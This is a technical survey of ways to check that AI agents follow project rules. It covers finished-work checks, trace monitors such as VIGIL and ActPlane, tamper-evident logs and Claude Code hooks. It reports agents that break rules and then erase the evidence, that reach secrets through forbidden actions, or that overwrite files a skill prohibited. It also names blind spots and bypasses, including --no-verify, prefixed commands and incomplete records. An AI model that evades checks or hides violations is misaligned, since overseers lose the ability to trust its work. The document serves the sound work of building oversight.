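A check can also be tested on examples. In Truong and colleagues' benchmark, most checks come with at least one case that follows the rule, one that breaks it, and one to which it doesn't apply. But a model that misreads a rule when writing the check can make the same mistake when writing the examples. TellOnce therefore uses a separate model call to label the examples without seeing the expected answers, and rejects the check if the labels differ from those answers. This catches careless errors, but both calls use the same model,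 so they may misread the rule in the same way.

A developer can review the examples much faster than the code. Truong and colleagues' rules average 12 words, and the checks 43 lines, so 20 rules would mean reading about 860 lines of code. For the pnpm rule, the examples might be these:

| Command | Folder | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| `pnpm add date-fns` | shop | allow |
| `npm install date-fns` | shop | block |
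| `yarn add date-fns` | shop | block |
| `npm install` | old documentation site | block |

A developer working on the web shop would see at once that the last line is wrong and could correct the check before an agent encountered it.

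## Checking finished work: files, changes and final state

A check on finished work reads the files the agent left or the data it changed. It needs no record of the session, and anybody can repeat it later on the same material.

### Text, syntax and imports

The simplest check searches files for a pattern. For the web shop's import rule, it could search every file in the UI folder for the word `database`. The check takes one line to write and works on any text. But it would also report a comment such as "prices come from the database", and it would miss an import from `@db/orders` if the project uses `@db` as a short name for the database folder.

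A linter avoids that false alarm by first turning the file into a syntax tree, a nested structure in which every import, function and variable is a separate labelled item. The check then examines only the imports. Some rules can only be checked with the tree. For example, "Prefer const over let" applies only to variables that are never reassigned, and a text search can't reliably identify those.

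A syntax tree describes one file, whereas an import graph describes the whole project, with an arrow from each file to every file it imports. (ContextCov's architecture checks use such a graph.) Suppose the web shop contains these files after an agent has added the page of past orders:

| File | Imports |
|---|---|
| `ui/orders-page` | `ui/order-table`, `shared/format-order` |
| `ui/cart-page` | `services/cart` |
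| `shared/format-order` | `database/orders` |
| `services/cart` | `database/carts` |

No UI file imports directly from the database folder, so the short ESLint entry reports nothing. A graph check starts at each UI file and follows imports until it finds no new files. It goes from `ui/orders-page` to `shared/format-order`, and then to `database/orders`. It can report the whole path, so the developer sees at once that the helper is the problem.

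The check also reports the path from `ui/cart-page` through `services/cart` to `database/carts`. This is probably a false alarm, because teams usually create a service layer so that pages can get data without accessing the database directly. If the developer sets the check to stop at the services folder, it will report only the path through the helper.

The graph can also be incomplete. A program can work out a file's name while running and then load it, and a check that only reads the code may miss the arrow for that file.

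### What the agent changed

Suppose three old pages in the shop already import from the database layer. A check of all the files will report them after every session, whatever the agent did. A program can find the agent's own violations by checking the versions from before and after the session and reporting only what is new.

Some rules are about changes, such as "Never modify upstream source code," which Zheng and colleagues found in an instruction file. Checking whether the agent kept this rule requires comparing the finished code with the earlier version.

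To check the import rule, the program has to build the import graph for the whole project, both before and after the agent's work. Checking only the files the agent edited can miss a violation. If `ui/orders-page` already used the helper `shared/format-order`, and the agent added the database import to that helper, a UI page now depends on the database even though no UI file has changed. Checking only the added lines can flag violations the agent didn't introduce. When an agent moves an old page to another folder, every line in it can look new, so the check attributes an existing import to the agent.

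### The state of a database or service

Agents that do office work or serve customers mostly change records. Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, compare the records before and after a task. They built working copies of four online services (Box for files, Slack for messages, Linear for project management, and Google Calendar) and stored each service's data in tables. A program copies all the tables before the agent starts and again when it finishes, then sorts the differences into added, deleted and changed rows.

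In one task, the service holds two copies of a text file about Argentina's 2001 economic crisis, one in the history folder and one misfiled in the main folder. The agent has to delete the misfiled copy and then add the tag "Latin_America" to the other if the text mentions Argentina. The check's two assertions require a deleted file that matches the misfiled copy and an updated file with the new tag. The check doesn't cover how the agent found the files.

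Pysklo and colleagues also require that nothing else has changed:

$$\Delta S \setminus \text{cover}(A, F) = \emptyset$$

Here Δ*S* is the set of all changes, *A* the task's assertions, and *F* a list of fields to ignore, such as the time of the last update, which changes automatically. The cover is the set of changes that *A* and *F* account for. If any change falls outside the cover, the agent scores zero on the task. An agent that satisfies eight of ten assertions but also deletes an unrelated record gets no points for the eight.

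Comparing the calendar's rows before and after the task is stricter than counting them. In the calendar task from HANDBOOK.md, the agent had to end up with exactly 286 events. An agent that deleted an old event and booked one of the three interviews twice would also have 286, although another criterion might catch the mistake. Comparing rows would show one deletion and four additions.

The drawback is that somebody has to list the expected changes for every task. Pysklo and colleagues had language models draft these lists for 224 tasks and people review them. Checking a permanent rule often takes much less work. To check "never delete customer records", a program only has to confirm that none of the deleted rows are customer records, and the same check works for any task.

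The benchmark also has the advantage that only the agent changes the tables. In a working web shop, customers place orders during the agent's session, and a comparison of the whole database would include those orders too. The shop would need a record of which account made each change.

### Running the program on a chosen case

Some rules are about what code does when it runs. Checking a function's text or syntax may not show whether it follows such a rule, because two functions can look different and return the same results.

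Mitsui (2026), in *Pinning Decisions Before Failure*, uses the example of a function that computes a sphere's volume from its radius. The request doesn't mention negative radii. One programmer might make the function stop with an error, while another might apply the formula anyway, which gives −33.51 for a radius of −2. If the team has decided on the error, running the function with a radius of 3.5 can't show whether it follows this decision, because both versions return the same volume. The check needs an input on which they differ, such as −2.

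Mitsui, an independent researcher, uses a language model to find such inputs. The model lists the points that a request leaves open. For each point, it writes two throwaway versions of the function that handle it differently, and proposes an input. A program runs both versions and rejects the input if the results are the same. Otherwise, a person picks one of the two results. The resulting record, which Mitsui calls a decision pin, contains the open point, the input and the chosen result. To check new code, a program runs it on that input and compares its result with the chosen one, with no model involved.

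An ordinary test suite often has no input that shows which reading of an ambiguous instruction the code follows. Mitsui had three models write 600 test suites for 40 small programming tasks, each with one point deliberately left open to two readings. Of those suites, 42.7% would pass whichever reading the code followed.

One model produced usable pins for 85% of the tasks and another for 90%. Mitsui then ran the pins on 703 newly generated programs, and they agreed with the benchmark's classification 96 to 97% of the time. This agreement only approximates accuracy, because the benchmark also classified each program by a single input and was sometimes wrong.

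The 24 disagreements all came from three tasks. In one, the pin would have rejected ten correct programs because its expected result came from a faulty sample program. In another, four programs crashed by accident on a negative number, and the pin counted the crashes as the deliberate error the decision required. A second input for each decision might have caught some of these mistakes.

Running the code can also expose a clash between rules. One rule in Mitsui's collection required a function to accept fractions, so that an input of 3.5 gives 29.75. Another required an error for invalid input. When both models received all twelve rules in the collection as text, they treated 3.5 as invalid and rejected it. Mitsui asked each model five times which existing rules conflicted with the one about fractions, and neither ever named the rule about invalid input. Running the function on 3.5 exposed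 the problem immediately. These were very small functions, though, and a part of a web shop that depends on a database and a payment provider is harder to run on its own.

### Real instructions and real commits

In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) measured agents' compliance in everyday work on public projects. They collected 621 versions of instruction files and 6,541 commits by GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and Codex from 268 projects, and matched each commit with the instructions in effect at the time.

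A language model extracted the instructions and identified those that were explicit, described something concrete an agent could do, and could be checked by a program from the finished work. For each of these, another model wrote ten candidate scripts and ten pairs of invented commits, with one commit in each pair following the rule and one breaking it. Voria and colleagues accepted a script only if it judged at least two pairs correctly and another script largely agreed with it.

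| Stage | Instructions | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate instructions | 14,902 | 100% |
| Explicit | 10,324 | 69.3% |
| Also concrete enough to act on | 8,726 | 58.6% |
| Also judged observable in finished work | 6,552 | 44.0% |
| With an accepted script | 4,123 | 27.7% |
| With at least one applicable commit | 2,053 | 13.8% |

Half of the accepted scripts had no commits to check, because no agent edited the relevant kind of file while the instruction was in force.

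For the remaining 2,053 instructions, mean compliance was 59.8%. Agents followed 54.4% of the instructions in every applicable commit, 37.3% in none, and only 8.3% in some but not all. The split is partly because many instructions had few applicable commits. Half had three or fewer, and the 540 with only one could only have compliance of 0% or 100%. But even among instructions with at least five applicable commits, agents followed 86.2% either every time or never.

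Agents followed instructions about implementation details more often than those about testing (63.6% against 49.2%). This was the only difference between categories that remained when Voria and colleagues excluded the instructions with little evidence. Copilot's commits complied more often than Claude Code's (66.0% against 52.2%), but the two agents worked in different projects with different instructions, so this doesn't show that Copilot is better at following instructions.

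### Passes with nothing to examine

Most of the scripts look for a violation and report a pass if they don't find one. If a commit only changes a settings file, a script for the web shop's import rule would find no forbidden import and report a pass. This vacuous pass is no evidence of whether the agent follows the rule. When Voria and colleagues ran the accepted scripts on a commit with no relevant files, 62.3% of them reported a pass.

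Counting vacuous passes, where the rule didn't apply, makes compliance look better than it is. Suppose a rule forbids a certain import in UI code. An agent makes ten commits, four of which touch UI code, and two of those contain the import. The agent followed the rule in 50% of the commits where it applied, but a script that also passes the other six reports 80%.

Voria and colleagues therefore filter the real commits before running the scripts. For each instruction, the filter collects the file types that appear in the invented commits, such as `.py` for Python files, or an exact name such as `Dockerfile`. A script runs on a real commit only if the commit touches at least one matching file. Otherwise the commit doesn't count for that instruction. Instructions that concern only commit messages or branch names apply to every commit.

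The filter removes only the clearest cases. In the web shop, it would exclude a commit that changes only a `.json` settings file but keep one that changes the payment code, because the payment code and the UI code are both in TypeScript files. The script would then report another vacuous pass. A team that writes its own checks can avoid this by adding a third verdict, "nothing to examine", and recording how many files each check examined. If an import check's count of UI files stays at zero for a month, somebody has probably renamed the folder.

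### Scripts that test the wrong thing

One of the researchers compared 94 accepted scripts with the instructions they were meant to implement and judged 67 (71.3%) faithful. Given the sample size, the true share could be anywhere from about 62% to 80%.

The most common fault was treating an example as a requirement. If an instruction says to name each test file after the code it tests, "for example `cart.test.ts`", a faulty script might require a file called `cart.test.ts` and reject `orders.test.ts`. Such a script is stricter than the instruction, so it understates compliance.

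The scripts also received the full text of each changed file before and after the commit, but not a list of the changed lines. A script that checks the file as a whole may count an old violation against the agent. It may also miss a new violation because older text in the file satisfies the check.

True compliance could be above or below the reported 59.8%. Vacuous passes that get through the filter raise the figure, but Voria and colleagues acknowledge that the overly strict scripts lower it and that they can't tell which effect is larger. They describe their rate of non-compliance as a floor, which would be right if vacuous passes were the only problem.

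Faulty scripts may also have exaggerated the split between instructions that agents always follow and those they never follow. A script that requires `cart.test.ts` will fail almost every commit, and one that can't detect any violation will pass them all. Agents may therefore have followed some of the 37.3% of instructions scored as never followed. Excluding instructions with few commits doesn't correct these errors.

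Better scripts are probably possible, because Voria and colleagues used a fairly small model that runs on a local computer. Reviewers found fewer faults in the checks that Claude Opus 5 wrote for Truong and colleagues, although those checks covered different rules.

### What finished work doesn't show

Like the test rule, the rule "Run the linter" may leave no trace in the files, because a linter that finds nothing to correct changes nothing. Voria and colleagues found 767 explicit and concrete instructions about building and running the project, and judged only 189 of them observable in the finished work.

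An agent can also break a rule and then remove the evidence, perhaps with good intentions. Suppose an agent told to use pnpm runs `npm install`, notices that npm has created `package-lock.json`, deletes the file and starts again with pnpm. The finished project looks as if the agent had used pnpm from the start. This hardly matters if the team only wants everyone to have the same package versions. It is more serious if an agent deletes a customer's record and restores it an hour later, because the customer may have been unable to log in during that hour. An agent that breaks a rule only by reading a confidential record may leave the data unchanged, in which case checking the final data would not reveal the violation.

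An agent can also reach a correct answer through a forbidden or careless step. *GroundEval* (2026) describes an agent that answers an engineer's question using a customer record that only the sales team may see. Another agent searches only one of the places where an incident review might be, then reports that nobody wrote one.

*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes a customer-service session from τ²-bench in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, cancelled two duplicate flight bookings. The final database was correct, and the session received a perfect score. But the airline's policy forbids writing to the customer in the same message as a tool call, and the agent had done this four times. A model judge, not a program, found these minor violations, which a comparison of the database could not have revealed.

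*ScopeBench* (2026) suggests how much a check of finished work can miss. It tests whether agents under pressure to obtain a secret string of text stay within the systems and accounts they are allowed to use. A program that examined what the agents handed in caught 227 of 558 violations, and a model judge found the other 331 in the traces. If the judge was right about all of them, the program's recall was 41%. In 46 of the missed cases, the agent had obtained the secret through a forbidden action but left it out of its answer. In the other 285, it had tried something forbidden without getting the secret, so its answer contained no evidence of the violation. The share of violations missed would probably be lower in ordinary work, where agents have less reason to cross a boundary.

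The obvious remedy is to record the steps as well. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) combines copies of the environment from before and after the run with a log of every tool call and resource access. All of this evidence comes from sources the agents can't manipulate.

### How many rules leave a mark

Zheng and colleagues counted 83% of policies as observable from run-time events, while Voria and colleagues counted 44% of instructions as observable from finished files. The percentages have different denominators, so we can't conclude that run-time events reveal nearly twice as many rules.

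| Study | Evidence | Counted among | Observable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voria and colleagues, all files | Finished work | 14,902 candidate instructions | 44.0% |
| Voria and colleagues, all files | Finished work | 8,726 explicit and concrete instructions | 75.1% |
| Voria and colleagues, human-checked sample | Finished work | 2,114 confirmed instructions | 27.7% |
| Voria and colleagues, human-checked sample | Finished work | 1,145 explicit and concrete instructions | 51.1% |
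| Zheng and colleagues | Files and run-time events | 1,361 policies | 83% |

Zheng and colleagues excluded descriptions before calculating their 83%. The closest equivalent in Voria and colleagues' study is the set of explicit and concrete instructions. A language model labelled 75.1% of these as observable, but the share fell to 51.1% after a person checked a sample, with over 90% of the corrections to this label changing a "yes" to a "no". The 51.1% and the 83% still aren't exactly comparable, because Voria and colleagues required that a reasonably simple program could check the rule, while Zheng and colleagues only asked what kind of evidence checking it would need.

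The shares that Zheng and colleagues report for their tiers are easier to compare because they all have the same denominator. Of the policies, 38% concern the contents of files and 45% concern run-time events. Some of the run-time policies can also be checked from finished work. For example, comparing two versions is enough to check the policy about upstream source code.

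## Checking the record of actions: order and history

A monitor is a program that reads the trace one event at a time and keeps track of what has happened. To check "Run the full test suite before committing", a monitor only has to track whether the full suite has passed since the last edit. It can store this as a flag, which is either on or off. A passing run of the full suite turns the flag on, and any edit to the code turns it off. If the flag is off at a commit, the monitor reports a violation.

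Suppose an agent changes the web shop's postage calculation, runs all the tests and they pass, then makes one more change and commits. The table shows two versions of the flag throughout this session. In the simpler version, edits don't turn the flag off.

| Event | Flag that edits turn off | Flag that stays on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Edit | off | off |
| 2. Full suite passes | on | on |
| 3. Edit | off | on |
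| 4. Commit | off: violation | on: no violation |

The agent followed the rule literally, because it ran the full suite before committing. But it never tested the version it committed, which is presumably the point of the rule. Only the flag that is turned off by edits detects this problem.

The team also has to decide what counts as an edit. If every change to a file counts, and a formatting tool changes the files just before each commit, the monitor will report every commit.

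### The rule as a formula

Temporal logic is a notation for statements about the order of events. In this notation, the literal rule is

$$G(\text{commit} \rightarrow O\,\text{pass})$$

and the intended rule is

$$G(\text{commit} \rightarrow (\neg\text{edit}\;\, S\;\, \text{pass})).$$

The words stand for kinds of event, so "pass" is true at an event where the full suite passes. The symbols mean the following:

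- *G* ("always", as in the refund rule): true at every event in the trace.
- → ("if … then"): if the left side is true, the right side must be too. The rule therefore demands nothing at events other than commits.
- *O* ("once"): true at this event or an earlier one.
- ¬ ("not").
- *S* ("since"): *A S B* is true if *B* was true at some event so far, and *A* has been true at every event after that one, including the current one.

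The second formula holds if, at every commit, there has been no edit since a passing test run. In the example, the tests pass at event 2, but event 3 is an edit, so the right side is false at the commit.

A program can work out "since" from the current event *i* and the previous result:

$$\text{flag}_i = \text{pass}_i \,\lor\, (\neg\text{edit}_i \land \text{flag}_{i-1})$$

where ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and". This is the flag from the table. The monitor never has to reread the trace, and its memory doesn't grow with the length of the session.

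Basic temporal logic, however, has no way to count events. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods, points out that a limit on a rate over a period of time needs a richer language or a special encoding. An example of such a limit is the rule "The tests must pass before at least 95% of each week's commits."

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) adds variables, so that a rule like "every opened file must eventually be closed" applies to each file separately. It also requires every file path, identifier and number in the agent's final answer to have appeared in a tool output recorded in the trace. This check can catch an invented file name, but not a false statement about a real file.

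One study suggests that agents are particularly weak at following rules about order. It gave seven models procedures that required between 2 and 50 tool calls, and every model did worst on the rules about the overall sequence of calls. But the tools had names like `tool_a` and only did arithmetic, so agents may find it easier to keep the steps of a familiar job in order.

### VIGIL: one procedure for many rules

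*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks all of a team's rules with the same procedure, so the team doesn't have to write a monitor for each one. It was built for skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that teach an agent a particular job, such as editing spreadsheets.

VIGIL first turns each tool call into a typed event, which records the kind of action, its named arguments, whether it succeeded, and a limited extract of the output. VIGIL records the same kind of event whether an agent reads a file with a shell command or a dedicated tool.

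Claude Opus 4.6 then drafts the rules in VIGIL's formal language, using the skill's documentation and a list of the actions and values that occur in the run. An ordinary program validates the drafts and lists any rule it can't connect to the run as unsupported. VIGIL doesn't check unsupported rules, so someone should read the list.

The language has six standard forms. One requires a certain action to come before another, which is enough for the literal test rule. The intended rule fits the "until" form, which forbids an action after some trigger until a third event happens:

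$$\text{until}(\text{edit},\ \text{pass},\ \text{commit})$$

After an edit, the agent may not commit until the tests pass. This "until" rule is slightly weaker than the formula with "since", because an agent that commits a colleague's unfinished changes without editing or testing anything breaks the formula but not the rule.

A rule can also require two steps to concern the same object. In one run, an agent processing dashboard-camera video estimated how the camera had moved, used the estimate to find moving objects, and then validated the final result. The rule required it to validate the estimate before using it, and it hadn't. If the agent had first validated some other file, a rule that checked only the order of steps would have missed the violation. VIGIL's rule names the estimate in both steps, so it would still detect it.

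### How the solver finds the offending call

VIGIL hands each rule to an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. Some of the statements are the facts of the run, such as "event 3 is an edit" and "event 2 came before event 3". The others express what the rule requires. If they can't all be true, the run broke the rule:

$$\text{unsat}(\text{facts} \land \text{requirement}) \;\Leftrightarrow\; \text{the run breaks the rule}$$

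where "unsat" means that no assignment makes all the statements true. VIGIL makes one such query for each rule.

The requirement sets one condition for each event. Under the "until" rule, the tests must pass between an edit and any later commit. In the example session, event 1 meets this condition because the tests passed at event 2, but event 3 does not. Events 2 and 4 aren't edits, so they meet their conditions automatically.

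When the statements conflict, the solver can return an unsatisfiable core, a smallest set of conditions that contradicts the facts. Here the core contains only the condition on event 3, so VIGIL identifies the second edit as the start of the violation. When a rule requires one action before another, VIGIL identifies the action that came too early. During a live session, VIGIL would hold back the commit call.

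The facts already determine whether each condition is true, so an ordinary program could evaluate the rules without a solver. The typed events probably matter more than the solver. When Li and colleagues stopped VIGIL from extracting the arguments of commands, it found 63.9% of violations in their main test, compared with 95.8% for the full system.

### VIGIL's results

The main test used 152 recorded runs from two existing benchmarks, SkillsBench and Skill-Inject. Of these, 72 broke a rule and 80 didn't. For SkillsBench, the researchers used a language model to search more than 4,000 runs for likely violations, then inspected each candidate by hand. Skill-Inject has no recorded runs, so they ran its tasks in Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. They chose the clean runs at random from the same sources and inspected those too.

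| System | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 95.8% | 89.6% |
| Model judge (Claude Opus 4.6) | 66.7% | 90.6% |
| Progent | 55.6% | 46.0% |
| AgentSpec | 47.2% | 73.9% |

Progent and AgentSpec check each call when the agent proposes it, so they do poorly on rules that depend on earlier steps. VIGIL was barely better than the model judge on AgentDojo, a benchmark where a single call is usually enough to reveal the violation.

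The labelling probably favours VIGIL. Li and colleagues counted a run as a violation only if they could identify both the broken rule and the responsible events in the trace, and they discarded unclear cases. The test therefore contains few violations that a trace doesn't show. In one of the three violations that VIGIL missed, the relevant steps happened inside a script, so the trace didn't show them.

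Precision also depends on how common violations are, and nearly half of the test runs contained one. Suppose the web shop's agents break a rule in 20 of 200 sessions. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, VIGIL would catch about 19 of the 20 but also flag 10% of the 180 clean sessions, or 18. Its precision would be only about 52%, though reading 37 reports is far less work than reading 200 sessions.

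Li and colleagues also ran VIGIL on 216 executions of skills that companies and open-source projects distribute. It raised 44 alerts, and they confirmed 34 of them, a precision of 77%. They don't say how many violations VIGIL missed, so the recall is unknown. The agents carried out the tasks, but the researchers had replaced external commands with stand-ins that only logged the call.

Some of the 34 were plain violations. A Databricks skill requires the agent to stop if a certain program is missing or older than version 0.292.0. The agent checked the version, didn't get a match, and continued. Another agent overwrote an existing `AGENTS.md` although its skill prohibited this.

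Other cases were faults in the skills themselves. An agent using NVIDIA's skills kept resubmitting failed jobs to expensive processors, because no rule limited the number of attempts. NVIDIA acknowledged the problem. The discovery is useful, but the agent didn't break a written rule, so the 34 cases don't measure how often agents disobey their instructions.

### ActPlane: checks in the operating system

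VIGIL's record, like any record kept at the tool layer, misses the effects of programs that the agent starts. ActPlane, which Zheng and colleagues built alongside their study of instruction files, gets its events from the operating system instead. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. There it can observe every program that starts, every file that a program opens, changes or deletes, and every network connection, whichever program is responsible.

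In ActPlane's language, the web shop's test rule could look like this:

```
rule fresh-tests:
  kill exec "git" "commit"
    if AGENT unless after exec "pnpm" "test" exits 0
    since write "**/*.ts"
  because "Run the full suite again, then commit."
```

`AGENT` marks the agent and all the programs it starts. The `after` part turns the flag on when `pnpm test` succeeds (exit code 0). The `since` part turns it off when anything changes a TypeScript file. Without the `since` part, the flag would stay on permanently, which matches the literal rule. If the flag is off when `git commit` starts, ActPlane ends the `git` process.

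For rules about where data goes, ActPlane uses labels, which are marks on processes, files and network addresses. A process that reads the `.env` file gets a label. If it then writes a temporary file, the label spreads to that file and to any process that later reads it. A rule can forbid labelled processes from connecting to the internet. Like the flag, the labels summarise the history, so ActPlane doesn't have to search a log. But labels are normally added and not removed, so in a long session the rule can also restrict processes that no longer have anything to do with the passwords in `.env`.

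The `because` text tells the agent which rule it broke and how to comply. An ordinary sandbox would return only a general error such as "permission denied".

### How much ActPlane detected

Zheng and colleagues sampled 38 rules from 15 projects, all of a kind the operating system can check. For each rule, Codex with GPT-5.5 produced three sessions that broke it and two that didn't, 190 in total. Claude Opus 4.6 translated the rules for ActPlane and for two of the three comparison systems. In the main test, Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open model, was the agent that received the feedback, and it also judged the outcomes.

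ActPlane detected 77.2% of the 114 violations. The other three detected 34 to 40%:

- a prompt filter, in which a language model allows or blocks each tool call,
- fixed text patterns applied to tool calls,
- FIDES, which tracks labels on data but only at the tool layer.

With DeepSeek V4 Pro in place of Qwen3.6-27B, ActPlane again had the best overall score.

The size of the gap depends on which sessions were tested. All the systems did about equally well when the tool call itself broke the rule. ActPlane was ahead mainly when a program started by the agent broke the rule, and two of the three violating sessions for each rule were of this type. The gap would be smaller in a project where agents mostly break rules directly.

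The messages made the agent much more likely to correct its course. It did so after 97.7% of detections with the messages, but after only 31.4% in a version of ActPlane that returned only a general error. The detection rate in that version was almost the same (75.4%).

Most of the missed violations came from rules the model had translated too narrowly. Zheng and colleagues gave the model the evidence for each miss and had it revise the rule once, after which ActPlane caught violations in 26 of the 28 sessions it had missed. But they reran the same sessions, so this doesn't show that the revised rules would catch new violations. Rules that were too broad caused most of the false alarms, which affected 18 of the 76 clean sessions.

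The benefit was smaller on complete coding tasks. Zheng and colleagues selected 21 OctoBench tasks with rules that ActPlane can check. Compared with no enforcement, the score for items specifically about compliance rose by 2.8 percentage points, although scores for the user's requests rose by 9.9.

ActPlane adds little computing time. With 32 rules loaded, it slowed a replay of an agent's tool calls by 1.9%. A build of the Linux kernel, which starts many processes, took up to 8.4% longer with 100 rules. No rule fired during these measurements.

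### What a trustworthy record needs

All these checks depend on a complete record. If the second edit is missing from the example trace, the monitor passes a commit that it should report. If a passing test run is missing, it may report a commit that was fine. If the commit is missing, the monitor has nothing to check. VIGIL is especially vulnerable to gaps because it treats anything missing from the trace as something that didn't happen.

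Records can have gaps even when nobody tampers with them. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found such gaps in records from SWE-agent, a widely used research harness that accepts one tool call per turn. When the model sends several at once, SWE-agent rejects them, requests a single call, and records neither the model's message nor the rejection. In runs with GPT-5.5, 19 of 28 records lacked tool calls for this or a similar reason. The rejected calls never ran, so these gaps could hide an attempted `npm install` but not a finished one. Across five harnesses, 33 of 365 records would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

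A reader can't tell from the harness's record alone that something is missing, so Dai and colleagues tested adding a second record, kept outside the harness. This ledger logs everything that passes between the harness and the model, every process that starts and every file that changes. A program then compares the two records. Anything only in the ledger was omitted from the harness's record, and anything only in the harness's record was invented or altered.

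In the test with GPT-5.5, which used comparison rules fixed in advance, the program found 64 of 66 deliberate alterations. It raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records; in the 15 it flagged, SWE-agent had left out calls. In an earlier test, the best model reader, given only the harness's record, noticed about half of the alterations.

The web shop's server already keeps a partial second record, the history of the commits it receives, so a program can look for commits there that don't appear in the trace. A check can also store a fingerprint of the code when the tests pass and compare it with the fingerprint of the committed code. If the two match, the agent committed the code that passed the tests, even if the trace is missing some edits.

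The order of events can be uncertain when an agent does several things at once. Suppose the full test suite takes ten minutes and the agent edits a file during the fifth. The tests may have already read the old version of that file. If the trace records the test run only when it ends, the run appears to come after the edit, and the monitor turns the flag on. To avoid this, the trace needs to record when each command starts and ends. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a tamper-evident log that aims to put events in a single verifiable order and record which ones overlapped.

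The agent must also be unable to alter the record. Many designs use a hash chain, in which every entry contains a fingerprint of the previous one, so that changing or deleting an entry breaks the chain. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes one that also numbers the entries, which lets the verifier tell a missing entry from a changed one. But anyone who can rewrite the whole log can compute a new chain. The only way to detect this is to compare the log with a fingerprint stored elsewhere.

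A hash chain also can't show that the log was complete or true when it was written. Dai and colleagues made a harness omit or invent an entry in 28 runs, and the harness's hash chain still passed verification every time. *Agent Flight Recorder* excludes completeness from its goals. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) examines whether the log stays complete when the system is busy, which matters for a company running many agents at once.

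Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that if an agent and its operators write all the records, and could have left out a violation, no check of those records can establish that the agent always followed a rule. Signatures don't help, because the remaining entries are still genuine. The proof assumes that the operators may leave out actions but never invent them.

Showing that an agent broke a rule takes much less evidence. One commit made after an edit, with no passing test run in between, is enough if the record of test runs is complete for that period. Zhao describes a company that claims a person approved every email with an attachment that its agent sent. For one email, the server's log of approvals for that hour was lost. Zhao argues that the verdict on that email should be "undecidable", because a missing approval in an incomplete log doesn't show that nobody gave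 one.

From December 2027 at the earliest, Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically. Zhao points out that the article doesn't specify which records would prove a particular claim or who should write them.

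## When a check runs and what follows a violation

A monitor can detect an untested commit when the agent runs `git commit`, or weeks later from the stored trace. The verdict is the same either way, but after weeks the change may be live and other work may depend on it.

### One task, six points for a check

Suppose again that an agent adds a page of past orders to the web shop. It installs a date-formatting package with `npm install`, imports directly from the database layer, runs three of the 400 tests and commits.

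| When the check runs | What it can examine | What the team can still undo | What the delay costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a tool call | The proposed call and the current state | Nothing has happened yet | Nothing, but every call waits for the check |
| After a tool call | Also the call's result | File changes, but not a sent email | One step |
| When the agent says it is done | All the files and most of the trace | File changes | Some rework in the same session |
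| At commit | The files about to enter the history | The commit, while it is on one machine | Some rework, perhaps of several edits |
| In continuous integration | The submitted version, in a clean copy | The change, before the team merges it | The session may be over, so somebody has to start another |
| In a later audit | Many sessions and their consequences | Less, because other work may depend on the change | Every repetition in the meantime |

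The best time to check the pnpm rule is before the command runs, because the command contains everything the check needs. A package may also run its own script during installation, so deleting the package later may not undo all its effects.

An early check suits the import rule less well. An agent may add a direct import to get the page working and replace it a few minutes later, and a gate would block this harmless intermediate step. A check after each edit would raise the same false alarm, although it would only send the agent a message. A check that runs once the agent says it has finished avoids this problem, because any forbidden import it finds is one the agent has left in.

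Anthropic recommends using Claude Code's `Stop` event for checks that must see every changed file, because Claude can change files through shell commands as well as through its editing tools. But `Stop` occurs whenever Claude finishes responding, so a check for missing documentation will report a violation too early if Claude pauses halfway through a task to ask a question.

Git, which keeps the project's history, can run a program before every commit, whether a person or an agent makes it. An agent can get around this check with Git's `--no-verify` option, which skips the program. A continuous-integration server is normally outside the agent's control and can run all 400 tests itself, so the team learns whether the submitted version passes, whatever the agent did. But the server usually doesn't have a trace of the agent's actions, so it can't detect that the agent ran `npm install` if the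 agent has removed the evidence from the files.

Some teams check the same rule at several points. *Agent Hooks*, a project's documentation page, describes searching the code for passwords when the agent stops, before each commit, and on the continuous integration server. A machine without the search program skips the search before a commit, whereas the server reports a failure. But a password found on the server has already left the developer's machine and entered the project's history, so the team has to change the password as deleting the line isn't enough.

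A later audit requires someone to have saved the trace. Agentic Software Engineering's online guide *Hooks* suggests sending each session's transcript to a central log when the session ends. This is necessary on GitHub's cloud service for its Copilot agent because, when a job ends, the service discards any files that a check has written.

### How a hook refuses a call

Most coding agents let users attach their own checks through hooks. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* lists 33 events in Claude Code at which a user's program can run. The most useful for checking rules are `PreToolUse` and `PostToolUse` (before and after a tool call), `Stop`, and `SessionEnd`. Another event occurs when an instruction file loads, so a program can record whether the rules reached the model.

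This script, attached to `PreToolUse`, would enforce the pnpm rule in the web shop:

```bash
#!/bin/bash
command=$(jq -r '.tool_input.command')
if [[ "$command" == npm\ * ]]; then
  echo "This project uses pnpm, not npm." >&2
  exit 2
fi
exit 0
```

Before a shell command runs, Claude Code starts the script and passes it a description of the call. The script extracts the command with a small tool called `jq`. If the command begins with `npm`, the script prints a reason and ends with exit code 2. (An exit code is the number a program returns when it finishes.) Claude Code then cancels the call and gives the model the printed reason as the tool's error message, so the model can try `pnpm add` instead.

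Exit code 0 means that the script does not block the call, though Claude Code's permission rules still apply. Claude Code normally treats any other code as a fault in the script and lets the call go ahead. This includes exit code 1, which Unix programs conventionally use to report failure, so a check that reports violations this way does not block them.

An agent can also easily bypass the script by accident. The script misses `cd shop && npm install` because that command begins with `cd`. Anthropic offers a filter that examines each part of such a command, but describes it as best-effort and recommends permission rules for enforcing a firm ban.

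After a tool call, exit code 2 can't undo the call and only passes the reason to the model. At `Stop`, it makes Claude continue working.

Checking the test rule before a commit also requires the session's history. Claude Code gives each script the location of the transcript, but the file can lag behind the conversation, so a script that searches it for the last edit might miss one the agent has just made. A safer design is for another script to update the "tests passed" flag after each edit and test run, and for the commit script to read only that flag.

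GitHub's documentation, Cursor's *Hooks* and OpenAI's *Hooks* describe similar designs, but the vendors handle unexpected script behavior differently.

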